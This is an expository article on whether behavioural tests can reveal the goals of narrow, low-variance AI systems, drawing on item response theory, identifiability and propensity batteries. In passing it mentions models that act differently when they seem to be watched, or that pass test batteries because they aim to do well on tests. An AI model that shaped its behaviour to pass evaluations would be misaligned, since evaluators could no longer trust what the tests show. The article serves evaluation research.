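# Can behavioural testing reveal the goals of narrow, low-variance AI systems?

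## What would it take for a test to reveal a system's goal?

Behavioural testing means giving an AI system tasks and drawing conclusions about the system from what it does. Evaluators can use it on almost any system, including one whose internal workings they cannot read. Most behavioural tests measure what a system can do, but some evaluators also want to know the system's goal, meaning what its choices serve to bring about. Knowing the goal helps them predict what the system will do in situations they haven't tested. For example, a heating controller whose goal is to keep energy bills low will behave differently in an unusually cold week from one whose goal is to keep rooms comfortable, even if nobody could tell the two apart during a mild autumn.

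A system's goal is hard to infer from its behaviour when the system does one job and gives nearly the same kind of answer every time, because several goals may fit that behaviour. Most of the terms for describing this problem come from the philosophy of science, psychological measurement theory and econometrics.

### Dispositions

A disposition is what a system would do under specified conditions, and with what probability, even if those conditions never occur. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that when people credit an AI system with mathematical ability or a tendency to deceive, they are describing dispositions, whether or not they use the word. Fragility is the standard example. To call a wine glass on a shelf fragile is to claim that it would very probably break if someone struck it hard enough. Nobody can see this by looking at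 the intact glass, in the way they can see that an apple is red.

To measure fragility, an engineer takes glasses of one make, strikes them with increasing force and notes how often they break at each level. Voudouris and colleagues write the general form as

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour of interest (breaking), π stands for the relevant conditions (the force of the blow) and θ stands for the hidden properties of the thing under test (what the glass is made of and how thick it is). The measurer holds the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of v changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several conditions matter. A single setting of π yields a single point on it. A thousand gentle taps that leave the glass whole fix the gentle end of the curve very precisely and leave the rest open.

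The method needs a hypothesis, formed before testing, about which conditions matter, and a way to measure those conditions independently of the system's performance. Voudouris and colleagues doubt that item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer a hidden trait from test answers, meets this requirement when fitted to scores alone. The method does not need an explanation of the mechanism. An evaluator can find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing why it fails, just as an engineer can find the breaking force without knowing any chemistry.

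A good hypothesis about π also lets evaluators reason about conditions that are too dangerous to create. Engineers estimate a material's strength from its behaviour under safe loads, and Voudouris and colleagues propose predicting dangerous AI behaviour from safe tests in the same way. The prediction holds only if the same features of the situation govern behaviour in both safe and dangerous conditions, and Voudouris and colleagues call finding such features the main scientific challenge.

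Testers must also decide whether the disposition they are testing for belongs to the trained model or to the whole product. A fragile glass in a padded box rarely breaks, but it is still fragile. Similarly, many AI products surround a trained model with filters, fixed rules and databases, so a test of the whole product may reveal little about the model.

### Capabilities, propensities and goals

Voudouris and colleagues divide dispositions into capabilities, whose expression depends on the difficulty of a task, and propensities, whose expression depends on incentives that make an action more or less attractive. Addition tests a capability, since the probability of a correct sum falls as the numbers get longer or the steps multiply. Their example of a propensity is a model under pressure to give advice that its developers have forbidden. The evaluator varies how well the user justifies the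 request, how urgent the need seems and whether anyone appears to be watching. These changes may affect what the model writes without affecting what it is able to write.

Researchers do not all use "propensity" in the same way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) counts any systematic tendency as a propensity, including biases and stylistic preferences. It gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but also favours a certain age or gender. Its schedules are unfair or inefficient, although it could produce the best schedule if the data left out those attributes. The paper also notes that more capability never hurts performance, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. One of its test items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which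 pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, so both do worse than a system somewhere in between, which takes the second. Success therefore rises and then falls as risk aversion increases.

Interest in such measurements is growing, partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for attention to propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power. A battery like this can measure how risk-averse a system is, but it doesn't identify the goal for which the system takes risks.

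Researchers usually represent a system's goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or step, and describe the system as an optimiser that tries to make the total large. Whether a system has a goal in any deeper sense is a separate dispute. The representation is useful because a single reward function, combined with an assumption about how well the system optimises, predicts a choice, or a probability for each choice, in every situation the function covers. Inferring a goal from tests means working backwards from a limited number of observed choices to the reward function that would have produced them.

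### Narrow systems, and an invented example

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes narrow AI as "specialised to perform one specific task or a few very similar tasks". More precisely, a narrow system is competent only over a small range of inputs, actions and tasks. A chess program receives board positions and returns legal moves, a heating controller reads temperatures and sets valves, and a tumour-detection model takes in scans and marks possible tumours. Narrowness is a matter of degree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also classes self-driving cars as narrow, although their cameras take in far more information than a heating controller's thermometer does.

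A system's narrowness also limits how evaluators can test it. They can vary a chatbot's situation in dozens of ways, such as by adding a plea, a threat or a hint of surveillance, but a heating controller registers only temperatures. Most of the incentives that Voudouris and colleagues propose to vary have no equivalent for the controller, so evaluators can explore only a small space of conditions π.

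The following case is invented. A delivery company has trained a route planner for its vans in one city. The planner receives a depot, an address and a map with current traffic speeds, and it returns a route. Before putting it to work, the company's testers give it 200 journeys. On all 200 it takes the same kind of route, the direct one along main roads. For one of those journeys the options look like this:

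| Route | Distance | Time | Fuel | Choice of past drivers in the training logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 6 km | 12 min | 0.5 litres | Nearly always |
| Ring road | 9 km | 15 min | 0.8 litres | Seldom |
| Side streets | 7 km | 19 min | 0.7 litres | Never |

The main road ranks first in every column, and the same is true of the other 199 journeys. The planner may be minimising time, distance or fuel, or it may be copying the routes in its training logs. All four hypotheses predict exactly what the testers saw.

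### What "low variance" can mean

The planner's record shows little variation, which could mean several things. The testers might run one journey fifty times and get the same route each time, which is low variance across repeated runs of one test. They might run 200 different journeys and get the same kind of route on each, which is low variance across different tests. Or they might give the same journeys to planners from other companies and get similar routes from all of them, which is low variance across systems.

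Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two for test scores with a standard identity:

total variance = variance across questions + average variance across repeated answers to one question

Wang describes a model that answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its variance across repeated runs is zero, but its score would typically shift by about five on a new set of 100 questions from the same source, because it gets some questions right and others wrong. Large language models tend to vary from run to run. Older kinds of model, such as classifiers, usually return their single best answer, as do many narrow systems. Such a system's perfect repetition is largely a result of its design and is weak evidence about anything else.

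*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sources of variance in a model's output can differ greatly in size. The researchers asked 12 language models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, wording the request in 10 ways and running each version 100 times. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of model accounted for 40.94% of the variance, the wording for 36.43% and repeated runs for 10.56%, with the rest due to particular models responding to particular wordings. For the number of ideas, the model accounted for 51.25%, the wording for only 4.22% and repeated runs for 33.70%. The number of ideas a model gives could therefore look steady when the wording changes, yet vary widely when the same prompt is repeated.

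Missing answers can also be mistaken for consistent ones. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which separates the same three spreads, records a model's run-to-run variance as "undefined" rather than zero when the model gives fewer than two valid answers to a question, for example because it refuses. Measured variation also depends on how testers describe the output. The planner's 200 routes run through different streets, and they count as the same only because the testers sorted them by kind. A tester who recorded every turn would find plenty of variation, but this would not by itself reveal what the turns were for.

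How well a test can tell systems apart depends partly on how much their results vary. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined when a ranking of small language models would still hold for large ones. It compared the spread of scores across models with how much a single model's score fluctuated near the end of its training. The ratio of the two was a good guide (a correlation of 0.79), but neither was on its own. The route planner is an extreme case. If the company built four planners, one for each hypothesis, all four would return the same 200 routes. The spread between them would be zero, so reducing noise could not help tell them apart.

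### Ignorance that more data would cure, and ignorance that it would not

After 200 journeys, the testers may not know how often the planner fails to return a route, if failures are rare. More journeys of the same kind would gradually settle this. The testers also do not know whether the planner minimises time or distance, and another 20,000 journeys of the same kind would not help them find out.

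Econometricians have separated these two sorts of ignorance since the 1940s. Manski (2022) recounts in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that the economist Koopmans proposed in 1949 to imagine that the investigator already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, as if from unlimited data. Whatever remains unknown even then is a problem of identification. Statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, but identification problems can be solved only with stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

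A quantity is identifiable if the probabilities of the observable responses fix it uniquely. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, express this as a one-to-one relation, in which no two values of the unknown quantity lead to the same observations. Squaring, one of their examples, fails this condition. If the square of a number is 4, the number could be 2 or −2, and knowing the square more precisely does not help. Assuming that the number is positive would settle the question, but the answer would be only as secure as that assumption. A question is underdetermined when the evidence is compatible with more than one answer. The same problem arises in test theory, where many different causal structures can produce the same responses (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Validity*).

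An evaluator can usefully group goals into equivalence classes, sets of goals that predict the same behaviour on every test in the battery (the finite set of tests that the evaluator can in practice give). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea. It treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function R into observations, so two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are in the same class exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). Even unlimited data from that source can identify only the class, not which member of it produced the data. An extra test may split a class if some of its members predict different behaviour on that test, but it cannot merge classes that earlier tests separated.

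Some of the ambiguity inside a class is trivial. A planner that minimises minutes and one that minimises seconds have different reward functions but behave identically everywhere. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under one function and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 under another. The two functions differ only in their units and zero point, which affect no choice in any environment. The rest of the ambiguity matters. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), watching behaviour in a single task can never identify the reward function, because infinitely many others yield the same behaviour in that task. Time, distance, fuel and imitation of the logs are ambiguous in this second way, because they all fit the 200 journeys but could lead to different choices on the next one.

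Whether this should worry the delivery company depends on the conditions its vans will meet. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, suggest that task success alone may be an adequate test of a narrowly scoped model. That would be right if the model meets Skalse and colleagues' condition for harmless ambiguity, which is that every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The planner meets this condition as long as every future journey resembles the 200. But if the city halves the speed of traffic on the main road, the trip in the table takes 24 minutes by that road and still 15 by the ring road. A planner that minimises time then switches to the ring road, while one that minimises distance stays on the main road.

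## How is a hidden trait inferred from answers, and what if the answers do not vary?

Educational testers have long dealt with a simpler form of the delivery company's problem. They want to measure something they cannot observe, such as mathematical ability, from a list of answers. They call the unobserved quantity a latent trait, written θ, and each question an item. Item response theory (IRT) links the two. Its methods work well when a test-taker gets some items right and others wrong, but poorly when the answers are all right or all wrong.

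### The logistic model

A widely used version of IRT, the two-parameter logistic model, gives the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises around b, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. With a = 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds with probability 0.73, two units above with 0.88 and 4.6 units above with 0.99. Doubling a to 2 raises the probability at one unit above from 0.73 to 0.88. As a grows without limit, the curve approaches a step, where test-takers below b always fail and those above it always succeed.

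θ and b affect P only through their difference, so the zero of the scale is a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale. *Models*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on measuring AI systems, explains that testers can compare two systems with any suitable set of items, provided every item has a = 1 and the model fits. The odds of success are then e^(θ − b), and dividing one system's odds by the other's on the same item cancels b and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). Testers usually get a and b from the answers of many earlier test-takers or from ratings of the items. The examples below treat both as known.

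### From answers to an estimate

To infer θ, testers calculate how probable the observed answers would be at each possible value of θ. This probability, as a function of θ, is called the likelihood. If the answers are independent once θ is fixed, the likelihood is the product of one factor per item, which is P for a correct answer and 1 − P for a wrong one. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of θ at which the likelihood is highest.

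In *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, Briggs works through a test with two items, an easy one with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, and a harder, more discriminating one with a = 2 and b = 2. If a student gets only the easy item right, the likelihood is P₁(1 − P₂), which peaks at an ability of θ ≈ 1.05. If a student gets only the hard item right, the likelihood is (1 − P₁)P₂, which peaks at θ ≈ 2.1. Both students have one correct answer, but the second gets a higher ability estimate because the hard item is more discriminating.

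Independence can fail when items share something that θ does not capture, such as a reading passage. *Models* suggests checking for this by looking for leftover correlations between pairs of items. Independence also fails when testers repeat an item on a system that always returns the same answer. If a route planner always returns the same route for a journey, fifty runs of that journey give only one observation, but a likelihood with fifty factors would count it fifty times.

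### Perfect and zero scores

Suppose a student gets both of Briggs's items right. The likelihood is then P₁P₂, which is 0.44 at θ = 2, 0.96 at θ = 4 and 0.997 at θ = 6. It keeps rising towards 1 and never peaks. The slope of the log-likelihood explains why the same thing happens on any test. In the two-parameter model the slope is

Σ a(u − P)

where the sum runs over the items and u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a maximum the slope must be zero. After a perfect score every term is a(1 − P), which is positive at every finite θ, so a higher θ always fits better. After a score of zero every term is −aP, so a lower θ always fits better. Briggs fitted the model to the answers of 1,500 students on 31 mathematics items from a Colorado state test. Two students had perfect scores and one had a score of zero, and the software returned estimates of plus and minus infinity.

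An infinite estimate means that nothing on the test was hard enough to find where the test-taker's ability ends, not that the ability is unlimited. The answers still give a lower bound. On 200 items with a = 1 and b = 0, a test-taker with θ below about 4.2 has less than a 5% chance of getting everything right, so values that low are implausible. Every value from about 10 upwards fits the answers almost equally well. Harder items would usually solve the problem, because the test-taker would start to fail some of them.

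Testers who still need a number can add a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believed about θ before seeing any answers. They usually choose a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, assuming the test-taker comes from a population with that spread. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior distribution. Its peak is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate and its mean is the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate. Both are finite after a perfect score, because the likelihood never exceeds 1 while the bell curve approaches zero at extreme values of θ.

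The estimate then depends heavily on the prior. With Briggs's two items and the usual bell-curve prior, a perfect score gives a MAP estimate of about 1.57. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the estimate to about 2.49 for the same two answers.

The choice of estimation method can matter a great deal on a short, easy test. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete mastery. Of 1,000 people who took a five-item test, 298 answered every item correctly. Maximum likelihood gives all of them a score of 1.000, while the MAP estimate is 0.749 and the EAP estimate is 0.666, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.179. In a simulation with 20 items, the three methods agreed to within 0.07. The paper recommends flagging perfect scores like these instead of reporting the maximum-likelihood estimate as a trait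 level.

Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, proposed a correction to reduce the bias of maximum-likelihood estimates, which also handles perfect scores. The method multiplies the likelihood by a weight. *Item-Weighted Likelihood Method for Measuring Growth in Longitudinal Study* gives the weight for the one- and two-parameter models as the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the items locate each value of θ. This weight shrinks towards zero at both ends of the logistic scale, so the weighted likelihood has a peak. Magis and Verhelst (2016), in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability*, proved that Warm's estimate is finite for every pattern of answers, regardless of the number of items or their properties.

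For a perfect score on n items with a = 1 and b = 0, Warm's estimate works out as

θ = ln(2n + 1)

which is 5.99 for 200 items and 10.6 for 20,000. Testers would get the same figure by adding half a success and half a failure to the record. The estimate depends only on the length of the test, so two systems with very different abilities get the same one if both pass everything. Statisticians know this weight as Jeffreys' prior. Kosmidis (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, showed that it keeps estimates finite in a broad class of models and moves the fitted probabilities towards one half.

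Finite estimates for extreme scores are still very uncertain. *Insight orientation scale* includes a table for a questionnaire scored from 0 to 28, with no maximum-likelihood estimate for a score of 0 or 28. Warm's method gives estimates of −6.53 and 6.58 for these scores, with standard errors of about 1.6, compared with about 0.6 in the middle of the range.

### How much information an answer carries

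In the two-parameter model, the Fisher information of a test is

I(θ) = Σ a²p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of success on each item at that θ. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√I. The term p(1 − p) is also the variance of a right-or-wrong answer across repeated runs of one item. Apart from the factor a², low variance of this kind and low information are therefore the same thing.

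The table gives the information from 200 items with a = 1 and the number of items needed to match the precision of 200 items at p = 0.5.

| Chance of success on each item | Expected failures in 200 | Information | Standard error of θ | Items needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.14 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 0.24 | 556 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.71 | 5,051 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 2.24 | 50,051 |

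An item that the system passes 99% of the time contributes 0.0099 to the sum, about 1/25 of the 0.25 contributed by an item it passes half the time. An item's contribution also grows with the square of its discrimination, a. In Briggs's Colorado data, a ranges from 0.35 to 2.09, so the most discriminating item provides about 36 times as much information as the least discriminating one when each is at its most informative. An item is most informative when its difficulty equals the test-taker's ability, so testers try to choose items of about that difficulty.

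Standard errors from this formula are unreliable for perfect scores. On the bounded scale of *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, the information grows without limit as θ approaches 1, so the standard error is near zero for the people the test reveals least about. On the ordinary logistic scale, the information falls to zero and the standard error grows without limit for the same answers. The spread of the posterior distribution is a better guide, though it depends on the prior.

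A system that never varies across repeated runs has p equal to 0 or 1 on every item, so the formula gives zero information. If the items differ in difficulty, testers can still locate the system's ability by finding the hardest item it passes and the easiest item it fails, as the step-shaped curve suggests. *Models* counts repeated sampling as an advantage of testing AI systems rather than people, who usually see each item once, because it lets testers estimate a response probability directly. Testers lose this advantage when a system always returns its single best answer.

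### When too much of a trait also causes failure

The logistic model assumes that more of a trait never hurts, which is wrong for a propensity such as risk aversion. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore replace the single difficulty b with a band from b_l to b_u, and success requires θ to lie inside it:

P = A · σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ))

The first σ becomes small when θ is too low and the second when θ is too high. The slope is a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, so narrower bands have steeper edges. The factor A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes P equal 1 in the middle of the band, and P is close to 0.5 at each edge. If the upper edge goes to infinity, the formula becomes the two-parameter logistic model.

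One of their items offers a researcher $500 for certain, $400 for certain or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so the certain $500 is best. The item has the band [−1, 3] on a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion. A respondent with a mild taste for risk still chooses the $500, but one with a strong taste for risk takes the gamble. Even extreme caution doesn't cause a mistake, because the best option carries no risk.

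Suppose a battery has three kinds of item, with bands [−3, 1], [−1, 3] and [−2, 2], and a system passes every item. To pass the first kind reliably, θ must be below about 1, and to pass the second it must be above about −1. The third band extends beyond both limits, so it does not narrow the range further. Passing every item therefore places θ roughly within [−1, 1]. These limits are approximate because P falls gradually near the edges of each band. With a = 1, the chance of passing one item of each kind is 0.80 at θ = 0, 0.48 at θ = 1 or −1, and 0.08 at θ = 2 or −2.

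This perfect record does have a finite maximum-likelihood estimate, θ = 0. The estimate relies on the assumption that success becomes less likely as θ moves away from the middle of a band. A system that follows a sharp rule could have θ = 0.9, pass every item and still receive an estimate of 0. After 67 items of each kind, the model would place θ very close to 0 with high apparent precision. Yet whatever θ is, the model gives a perfect record on those 201 items a probability below one in a million, which suggests that it describes such a system badly.

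The route planner's record is even less informative. Here θ is how strongly the planner favours saving time over saving distance. The main road is both the fastest and the shortest route on all 200 journeys, so a planner would choose it at any value of θ. The band for every item therefore runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, P is 1 everywhere and the likelihood is flat. If we start with a prior, the posterior is the same as the prior. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish an item like this, which places no demand on the propensity, from one that demands exact neutrality. They describe an item by the two edges of its band rather than by its midpoint because both of these bands are centred on 0.

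### Twelve language models under graded prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied the band model to 12 language models. Ten were open-weight models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The study covered four propensities:

- a preference for red over blue
- risk aversion
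- a preference for social engagement over working alone
- ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters one does not know about

The main text describes about 250 items for each propensity, but the appendix gives between 348 and 359. Each item has three options. In one item, someone buying a new car can choose a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 or a yellow one that gets 21.2. The researchers kept the items easy so that failures would reflect bias rather than lack of ability. GPT-4.1 assigned each item a band using a written rubric with levels from −3 to +3.

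The researchers then gave every model seven system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede the question. The prompts ranged from an absolute preference in one direction (−3) through neutrality (0) to an absolute preference in the other (+3). For example, the +2 prompt for risk aversion was an instruction to take the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage in expected value. An eighth condition had no system prompt. The researchers estimated θ for each condition by maximum likelihood.

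The estimated θ mostly tracked the prompted level, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. The main exceptions were in social engagement, where the correlation was 0.12 for Nemotron and 0.30 for one version of Qwen 3. Models also differed in their defaults. Without a system prompt, for example, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is strongly risk-seeking.

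The prompts produced much of the variation that made these estimates possible. On colour preference, Llama 3.3 had a θ of −2.80 ± 0.17 under the most pro-blue prompt and 2.83 ± 0.18 under the most pro-red one. Both fits had a pseudo-R² of 1.00, which measures how much of the pattern in the answers the fitted curve explains. Without a prompt, its θ was −0.02 ± 0.21 and the pseudo-R² was 0.00. This is expected of a model that passes nearly every item, since its answers contain almost no pattern to explain. On social engagement, o1 without a prompt had a θ of −0.94 ± 1.96, again with a pseudo-R² of 0.00. The same ±1.96 appears beside five fits in the results, which suggests that the software fell back on a default value.

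The most extreme estimate was −13.68 ± 393.09, on a scale whose levels run from −3 to +3. It came from o1 under the prompt for absolute prudence, the −3 level of ultracrepidarianism. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call this fit unidentified, and leaving it out raises o1's correlation for that propensity from 0.72 to above 0.95. The appendix shows the underlying answers only as a plot, so the cause has to be inferred from the reported numbers. At θ = −13.68 the band model predicts failure on every item, because no band starts below −3, and the pseudo-R² was 1.00. The likeliest explanation is that o1 failed all or nearly all of the items, perhaps by declining to choose an option, and that the estimate diverged towards minus infinity, as it does after a score of zero. The standard error of 393 corresponds to a Fisher information of about 0.0000065, compared with about 200 for o1's estimate of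 −1.59 ± 0.07 under the next prompt, at level −2.

If a system fails every item, the estimate of θ can be worthless even with a pseudo-R² of 1.00, because any θ far enough outside the bands reproduces the system's answers.

With a language model, an evaluator can try a milder prompt after such a result. A route planner or heating controller has no system prompt, so evaluators cannot move it along the scale by prompting it, and retraining it with different preferences would produce a different system. Even for a language model, a shift under instruction mainly shows that the scale registers what the evaluator told the model to do. It does not show which goals the model's choices serve when nobody has given it a preference.

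In a separate part of the study, the researchers tested whether propensities help to predict success on new tasks. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would get an item right. One version used ratings of the item's demands on 18 capabilities, and another also used the item's propensity bands. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The first test used 360 questions about short passages, with half of the questions unanswerable from the passage. Adding the bands for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on the prompt.

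The second test used six existing benchmarks, including law-school and university admission tests, none designed to measure propensities. When the classifiers had trained on other items from the same benchmarks, adding the bands raised AUROC by only 0.0015 on average across 12 models, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). When the classifiers had trained on no items from the benchmark being tested, the gain was 0.019 (p = 0.0068), and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. This gain is small, but because it appeared on benchmarks absent from the training data, the bands probably capture something real about the items. The classifiers received each item's bands and not a system's estimated θ, so this result does not show that any particular estimate of θ is correct.

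### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, with 8,376 items. Each item states an objective and offers one option that serves it, one that expresses the bias and one that is wrong for some other reason. In an example from the rubric for cooperativeness, a virus is spreading through a network, and the system can either synchronise its firewall with other servers to block the virus or work alone and lose its own server.

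The items' bands are [−3, 0], [−3, 1], [−3, 2], [−2, 3], [−1, 3] and [0, 3]. Only θ = 0 lies inside all six, so a perfect record on this battery should in principle narrow θ more than the three bands in the earlier example did. This depends on the two shortest bands, [−3, 0] and [0, 3], which are the least certain. GPT-4o wrote the items to fit particular bands, and GPT-5.1 then rated them without seeing the intended answer. Over the whole battery, the rating matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. For the two shortest bands, exact matches fell to 8.8% and 7.7%, and GPT-5.1 tended to rate the items as extending past 0. If these bands do reach one level further, a perfect record again confines θ only to about [−1, 1]. Because language models both wrote and rated the items, there is no independent standard for deciding which bands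 are right.

Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate θ for any system. They propose to do so by using prompts to shift systems from −3 to +3, as in the earlier study. Even a precise estimate of 0 on all 28 propensities would not reveal the system's goal. Every item states an objective, and the system passes by choosing the option that serves that objective. A system could pass every item because its goal is to follow instructions, because its goal is to do well on tests, or because its own goals do not conflict with any of the stated objectives.

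## What must a set of tests contain to identify a hidden trait?

A different battery might separate the explanations that fit a perfect record on the 28 propensities, and test theory has exact conditions for when it would. Let α stand for all the unknown quantities in a model of the test, such as the system's trait and the items' difficulties. Let P_α be the probabilities that α gives to every possible pattern of responses. The model is identifiable if different parameters always give different probabilities:

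α ≠ α′ implies P_α ≠ P_α′

This is Basse and Bojinov's one-to-one relation, applied to all the unknowns in a test at once.

### Local and global identifiability

A trait value θ is locally but not globally identifiable when no nearby value gives the same probabilities of passing the test items, but a more distant value does. Suppose every item in a battery has the band [−2, 2] in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' model, with a = 1. Systems with θ = 1.5 and θ = −1.5 would both pass each item with probability 0.75, so even with unlimited data, testers could only narrow θ to these two values. Adding items with the band [−1, 3] would distinguish the two systems, since the first passes those items with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.33.

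The standard check for local identifiability uses the information matrix, which extends Fisher information to several parameters. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that under mild conditions the parameters are locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is nonsingular, meaning its rank equals the number of parameters. If the rank is lower, the parameters can move in some direction without changing the response probabilities, to a first approximation. A set of notes on the paper, titled *Rothenberg (1971)*, states one of the conditions, which is that the rank must be the same at all points near the one in question.

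Global identifiability is harder to prove, and Rothenberg's results on it cover special cases. In one, each parameter is the expected value of a known function of the data. A system's chance of passing an item meets this condition because it is the long-run average of the system's right-or-wrong answers. Testers can therefore always learn response probabilities from enough independent runs. The difficulty is inferring a trait or a goal from those probabilities.

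### One system and items of unknown difficulty

The Rasch model is the logistic model with every discrimination set to 1, so P = σ(θ − b). The earlier examples took the difficulties b as known. If they are unknown, the model is not identifiable, because adding the same constant to every θ and every b leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory* (2022) removes this ambiguity by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero. According to *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models* (Noventa, Ye and colleagues, 2024), this is the only local ambiguity in the Rasch model.

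Suppose testers have only one system, and they know its exact probability p_j of passing each of n items. Taking log-odds gives n equations,

θ − b_j = ln(p_j / (1 − p_j))

in n + 1 unknowns, namely one ability and n difficulties. A system that passes an item 88% of the time has log-odds of about 2 on it. It might be a system with θ = 2 facing an item with b = 0, or one with θ = 5 facing an item with b = 3. For one item, the information matrix for θ and b is p(1 − p) times

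| | θ | b |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | −1 |
| b | −1 | 1 |

and its determinant is zero. Each further item adds one equation and one unknown, so a longer test never closes the gap.

Setting b₁ = 0 makes the equations solvable, but this choice is only a convention. As San Martín, Rolin and Castro (2013) point out in *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter*, θ then equals the log-odds of a correct answer on item 1. This is useful for comparing systems that have all taken item 1, but for a system tested alone it only restates the pass rate on that item.

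A prior doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose testers give θ and b independent bell-curve priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then learn from a million runs of one item that θ − b = 2. The posterior for θ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, and another million runs would not narrow it. The priors alone determine how much of the difference is credited to an able system and how much to an easy item. San Martín and colleagues state the general rule that data update an unidentified parameter only through the identified ones.

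If testers independently know a single difficulty b_j, they can work out θ and then all the other difficulties. If they know all n, every item gives its own value of θ, and disagreement among these values would show that the model is wrong. They could get the difficulties from other systems' answers if all the systems share one difficulty scale. *Models* describes a way to check this. Under a shared scale, a system that does better than another on one item must do better on every item.

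The items must also be as hard for the new system as they were for the old ones. If the new system saw all the items in training, each may be easier for it by the same amount, and its answers will then look like those of a more able system. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows the same problem for two groups of test-takers. Raising one group's average trait and making every item correspondingly harder for that group leaves all the response probabilities unchanged. Testers can distinguish a difference in trait from a difference in item difficulty by including an anchor item, which they know from other evidence works the same way for both groups.

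More flexible models have more ambiguities. If discrimination varies between items, doubling every θ and b and halving every a leaves all the pass probabilities the same. Allowing for guesses creates a less obvious ambiguity, which San Martín and colleagues credit to Maris and Bechger. Suppose an item has b = 0.69 and a system that doesn't know the answer guesses correctly with probability 0.25. A system with θ = 0 then passes with probability 0.5, and one with θ = 1.39 passes with probability 0.75. An item with b = 0.41 and no lucky guesses gives the same two probabilities if the systems have θ = 0.41 and θ = 1.50.

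San Martín and colleagues prove that fixing the difficulty and guessing rate of one item removes this ambiguity, as long as at least two test-takers differ in their chances of success. Low variance across systems can therefore be enough to prevent identification. If every available system behaves alike, testers have no differences from which to learn about the items.

### Goals as categories

A goal is usually more like a category than a position on a scale. Latent class models suit this case. They assume that each system belongs to one of r unobserved classes, that a share π_i of systems belongs to class i, and that all members of a class have the same response probabilities. Responses to different items are independent once the class is fixed. Testers observe only the mixture

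P(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ π_i P(x₁ | i) ⋯ P(x_n | i)

where the sum runs over the classes, and they try to recover the shares and the response probabilities of each class.

Counting equations and unknowns does not show whether a set of tests can identify a hidden trait. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, recall an example by Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no items. The model has 14 unknowns and the data supply 15 free probabilities, yet infinitely many parameter values fit the same data, because the distributions that the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions.

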